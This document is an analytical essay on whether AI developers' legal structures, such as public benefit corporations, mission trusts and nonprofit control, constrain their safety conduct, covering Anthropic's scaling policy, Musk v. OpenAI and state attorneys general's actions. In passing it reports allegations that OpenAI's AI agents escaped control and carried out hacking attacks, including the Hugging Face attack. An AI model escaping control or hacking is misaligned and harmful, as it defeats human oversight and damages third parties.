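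Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He has complete control of shareholder votes and answers to no trustees, so a developer evidently doesn't need a body charged with protecting its mission to hold back a product. Leaders' opinions don't follow their companies' legal form either. When Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both publicly agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need one.

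### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's most important safety promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set out the safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. A 2024 revision let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to create the same danger without equivalent protections.

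Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. In return, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Suppose a new model is ready but its safeguards will take another three months. If Anthropic is six months ahead of everyone else, it should pause under both the 2023 and 2026 versions of its policy. If a competitor is level with it, only the 2023 version requires a pause. Leads in AI are usually short, so the second situation is probably more common.

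A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful developers carry on, and Anthropic would lose the money and influence it uses to argue for stronger rules. But a promise to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is.

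The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over military use, which Anthropic refused two days later. Within a week, the company gave up one difficult commitment and kept another. Legal form can't explain the difference, because the leaders, charter and trust were the same in both cases. More likely, the leaders had changed their minds about whether pausing alone would help, but not about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

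### Managers or mission bodies?

The previous version of the policy required Anthropic's board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes. The trustees therefore had a right to give their opinion on the February version, but could not veto it. None of them is known to have objected.

The trust's known decisions are board appointments. It put Jay Kreps, who runs a data software company, on Anthropic's board in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments matter, but outsiders can't tell which decisions about models would have gone differently with other directors. According to KSL, the board also has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Any ordinary company could set up the same kind of committee.

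OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger tool, because its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. The committee may well have helped decide to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI presented its pauses as the company's own decisions, and nobody has publicly credited the committee with any of them. The only clear case of a mission body overruling managers at either company is still the dismissal of Altman in 2023, which was reversed after five days.

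### Other explanations

The link between legal form and careful conduct is far from perfect, and with only five companies, even a perfect link would prove little. If someone ranked the five from most to least careful and legal form made no difference, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places by chance one time in ten.

The founders' beliefs are the most obvious confounder. Anthropic's founders designed its trust because they were already worried about safety, so if the company is careful, that worry may explain both the care and the trust. Regulators also push all five developers in the same direction, because California has required large developers to report serious incidents to the state since January 2026. The leaders of all five companies signed the White House accord in September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving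 its AI models*, although only two of the companies have a mission body.

Competition also makes the companies more alike. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each rewrote a safety policy so that its precautions would depend partly on what competitors did. These changes are decent evidence for the prediction of amoral drift, and they came from the two companies with the most elaborate protection against such drift.

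xAI is interesting because it changed its legal form. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, without announcing it, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own public purpose. xAI later missed its deadline for a safety framework and released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. In January 2026 California began investigating sexually explicit images that people had made with Grok without the subjects' consent, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

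These failures are hard to blame on the change of status, because xAI hadn't published a safety framework while it was a benefit corporation either, and its models were much less capable then. The episode is better evidence that the status did little to restrain Musk, since he could drop it without most people noticing. Delaware has also made it easier to drop. Since 2020, PBCs there have been able to become ordinary companies by a simple majority vote, unless their charters require a larger one.

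### Studies of public benefit corporations

Researchers who study PBCs have far more companies to work with, though hardly any of them build dangerous technology. Compliance with even the simplest duty has been poor. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had published the regular reports on social performance that their states required. The low rate shows that nobody was checking whether companies complied. But most were small businesses that may not have known about the rule, so the finding is weak evidence of what a company with Anthropic's lawyers would do.

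In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the purposes that the most economically significant public benefit corporations had put in their charters. They found most of these purposes too vague to have legal force or to serve as a reliable check on the company. They would probably have found "the long-term benefit of humanity" too vague as well.

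Investors don't seem to expect PBCs to give up much profit. *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, examined early investments in PBCs between 2013 and 2019 and found that ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms were backing them. Supporters of the form can take this as evidence that a public purpose doesn't deter investors. It may equally mean that investors think the purpose will make no difference when money is at stake.

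Good evidence on outcomes, such as accidents or injuries, is scarce, and it would be hard to interpret because people who already care about the public are more likely to found a public benefit corporation (PBC). Veeva, a software company covered by Boston 25 News, partly avoids this problem. It went public in 2013 as an ordinary company and became a PBC in 2021, so in principle one could compare it before and after. But this would be a weak test, because Veeva sells software to drug companies and its public purpose rarely conflicts with keeping them happy.

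The online marketplace Etsy held a private certificate of social responsibility, which it could keep only by becoming a public benefit corporation. In 2017, after activist investors had bought shares and the board had replaced the chief executive, Etsy let the certificate lapse. Because the company had never taken on a legal duty to pursue a public purpose, its shareholders didn't have to go to court to defeat one.

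### Musk v. OpenAI

If legal form mostly leaves managers free, its value depends on who can take them to court. The biggest attempt so far to enforce it that way is Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft as a defendant.

Three claims by Musk went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He argued that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust and breached it by turning the nonprofit's work into a business, that Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves at his expense, and that Microsoft helped OpenAI breach the trust. According to The Free Press Journal, he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

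On 18 May a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, after less than two hours of discussion. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day. Each claim had its own cut-off date, which IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives:

| Claim | Time limit | Musk filed it in | Harm before this date was too old |
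| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 2024 | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 2024 | August 2022 |
| Microsoft's help with the breach | 3 years | November 2024 | November 2021 |

OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft that year. Its lawyers argued that Musk, who had been close to the company, should have known long before 2021 where it was heading. Musk replied that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. On the witness stand, he compared this to the difference between suspecting that someone might steal your car and having it stolen, according to SFist.

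The comparison is self-serving, but it shows a real weakness in this kind of lawsuit. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, with capped returns in 2019, much larger investments in 2023 and uncapped shares in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that nothing bad had happened yet, but waiting for proof risked missing the deadline to sue.

Because Musk's claims were filed too late, the court never decided whether his donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether anyone got rich at the charity's expense. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, one point in the company's favour was that it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That is a good answer to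 the charge that OpenAI looted a charity, but a weaker answer to the objection that the charity was meant to develop AI without needing to make money.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. If he wins on the time limits, he will mainly get another chance to argue the rest of the case. xAI has already appealed there in a separate dispute with OpenAI over trade secrets. A claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law remained open after the verdict.

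### Why the public cannot usually sue

Musk's lawsuit could reach trial because he was a donor. Courts have long refused to let a charity's general beneficiaries sue it, mainly because there would be too many of them. OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit humanity, so if its beneficiaries could sue, some eight billion people could bring claims based on incompatible ideas of what it should do, and the charity would spend its money on legal fees.

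The law therefore makes the state's attorney general responsible for suing on the public's behalf. In California a few others can also sue, including the charity's own directors and people the attorney general authorizes. A director who loses a vote on the Foundation's board could therefore, in theory, take the majority to court. Doing so would take great determination, and she would normally lose the right to begin a case once she left the board.

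California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, compared with the three that Musk had as a donor. But nobody can force the attorney general to act. Musk named the attorney general, Rob Bonta, in his lawsuit, and Bonta asked the judge to remove him from it (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). The public's right to enforce a charity's purpose therefore depends on the priorities of one or two elected officials.

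### What attorneys general have done

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, used their power over charities to negotiate with OpenAI before its restructuring in October 2025. Bonta's office had investigated for a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's concessions, which include putting safety first, using charitable assets for their intended purpose and staying in California. Staying in California protects the state's jobs and tax revenue but does not benefit humanity as a whole. An official who has to pursue all three aims may trade one for another.

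Negotiating in advance has been the most effective enforcement against a frontier AI developer so far, because it kept the OpenAI Foundation in control. Such an agreement also discourages private lawsuits. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes Judge Gonzalez Rogers as deeply hesitant to undo what public officials had settled.

The Hugging Face attack tested whether the attorneys general would follow up. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after he and 14 other attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation within weeks. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which relays a Politico report, connects his investigation with the security commitments in the 2025 agreement. *Delaware DOJ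 launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's justice department served its own subpoena about a year after approving the restructuring.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, which would violate California's Unfair Competition Law. He also calls its testing a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct.

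OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The reply is fair about the other companies' incidents, but Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs before the attack that its agents were escaping. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta is suing both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose job is to keep the company safe. Neither of his two claims depends on charity law, the company's status as a public benefit corporation or the existence of a mission body, so he could have brought the same case against Google or Meta. OpenAI's special structure gave him a good deal of influence in 2025, but a year later he sued under laws that apply to everyone.

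The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each of the two defendants would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, but $25 billion if it counted a misleading statement to each of ten million users. Californian judges have some freedom in how they count. In 2022 an appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on the number of deceptive communications.

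Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it. Such an order could matter more than any fine, because it would give an outsider more say over OpenAI's research than any shareholder or trustee has now. But judges are usually reluctant to supervise a complicated business, and the federal government opposes state restrictions on AI. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, so the company could face several conflicting orders.

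### Who could enforce Anthropic's purpose?

Anthropic has never been a nonprofit, so no attorney general had the same chance to negotiate terms before it went public. An attorney general could still sue it for deceiving consumers or endangering the public, as Bonta has done with OpenAI.

Shareholders enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against the public interest, and they need at least $2 million of stock to sue. An investor with $2 million in Anthropic is more likely to complain about too much caution than too little. A charity or campaign group could buy the stock in order to sue, but it would then have to show that no sensible person would approve the directors' decision. Delaware's courts have barely begun to interpret that test for public benefit corporations.

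Anthropic's trust has a purpose of its own, and its designers wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, enforcement would fall to the managers they are meant to restrain and the investors they are meant to be independent of. KSL cites one safeguard from the filing for the share offering. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose even if the trust's special share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, but enforcing those provisions would fall to the same managers and investors.

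Securities law may be the most practical route to enforcement. A listed company that knowingly misleads investors about something important is liable to them, whatever its legal form. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley professor quoted by Boston 25 News, expects investors' questions to bring out far more information than Anthropic published as a private company. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the rest of the company's structure. But investors can recover only their own losses, so they have no claim over a danger that never affects the share price.

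### Tests for a listed company

When Google went public in 2004, its prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". The motto had no legal force, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei promised more specifically that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as Hindustan Times reported.

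Amodei's pledge is stronger than Anthropic's formal position. The Responsible Scaling Policy makes a pause depend on Anthropic's lead, and thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the industry does. Amodei mentioned neither condition. But he left the company to decide when it is confident, and pressure can make it reach that decision quickly. A court would probably treat his statement as a hope rather than a fact investors could rely on.

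Anthropic has already resisted political pressure once, when it refused Hegseth's demand. Business pressure is the harder case. The best test would come if a competitor were selling an equally capable model before Anthropic's own safeguards were ready. If Anthropic waited, it would be keeping a promise that is no longer in its written policy. The policy would let it release the model on the grounds that it lacked a sufficient lead, but doing so would break that promise.

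Amodei said that the share offering strengthened Anthropic's finances and therefore its resolve. He has a point about the short run, since the company already had $131 billion before the offering, according to thezvi. But its commitments for computing power far exceed its cash, so a long delay would test its resolve much better than a short one.

How a delay happens will matter as well as its length. Before training a model, Anthropic could publish which results would make it hold the model back, so that nobody has to rely on its word. It could let outside evaluators report whether the model produced any of those results. It could also say whether managers, the board's safety committee or the trust's directors decided. Investors may ask for some of this anyway, since a delayed model affects the share price.

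A further sign would be a change to the safety policy that loosens a rule shortly before the rule would have stopped a release. Companies have to revise these policies as they learn, so a revision that makes a rule stricter or corrects a mistake is no cause for suspicion. California's law requires a large developer to publish changes to its policy with its reasons, so outsiders will at least be able to compare the dates of those changes with the dates of releases.

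OpenAI will face a similar test if it goes public in 2027 as planned. To weaken the 2025 terms, it would need the agreement of the attorneys general, and two of the officials who would have to agree are now investigating or suing it. Their power to refuse protects the public in a way that Anthropic's shareholders and trustees don't, for as long as those officials and their successors want to use it.
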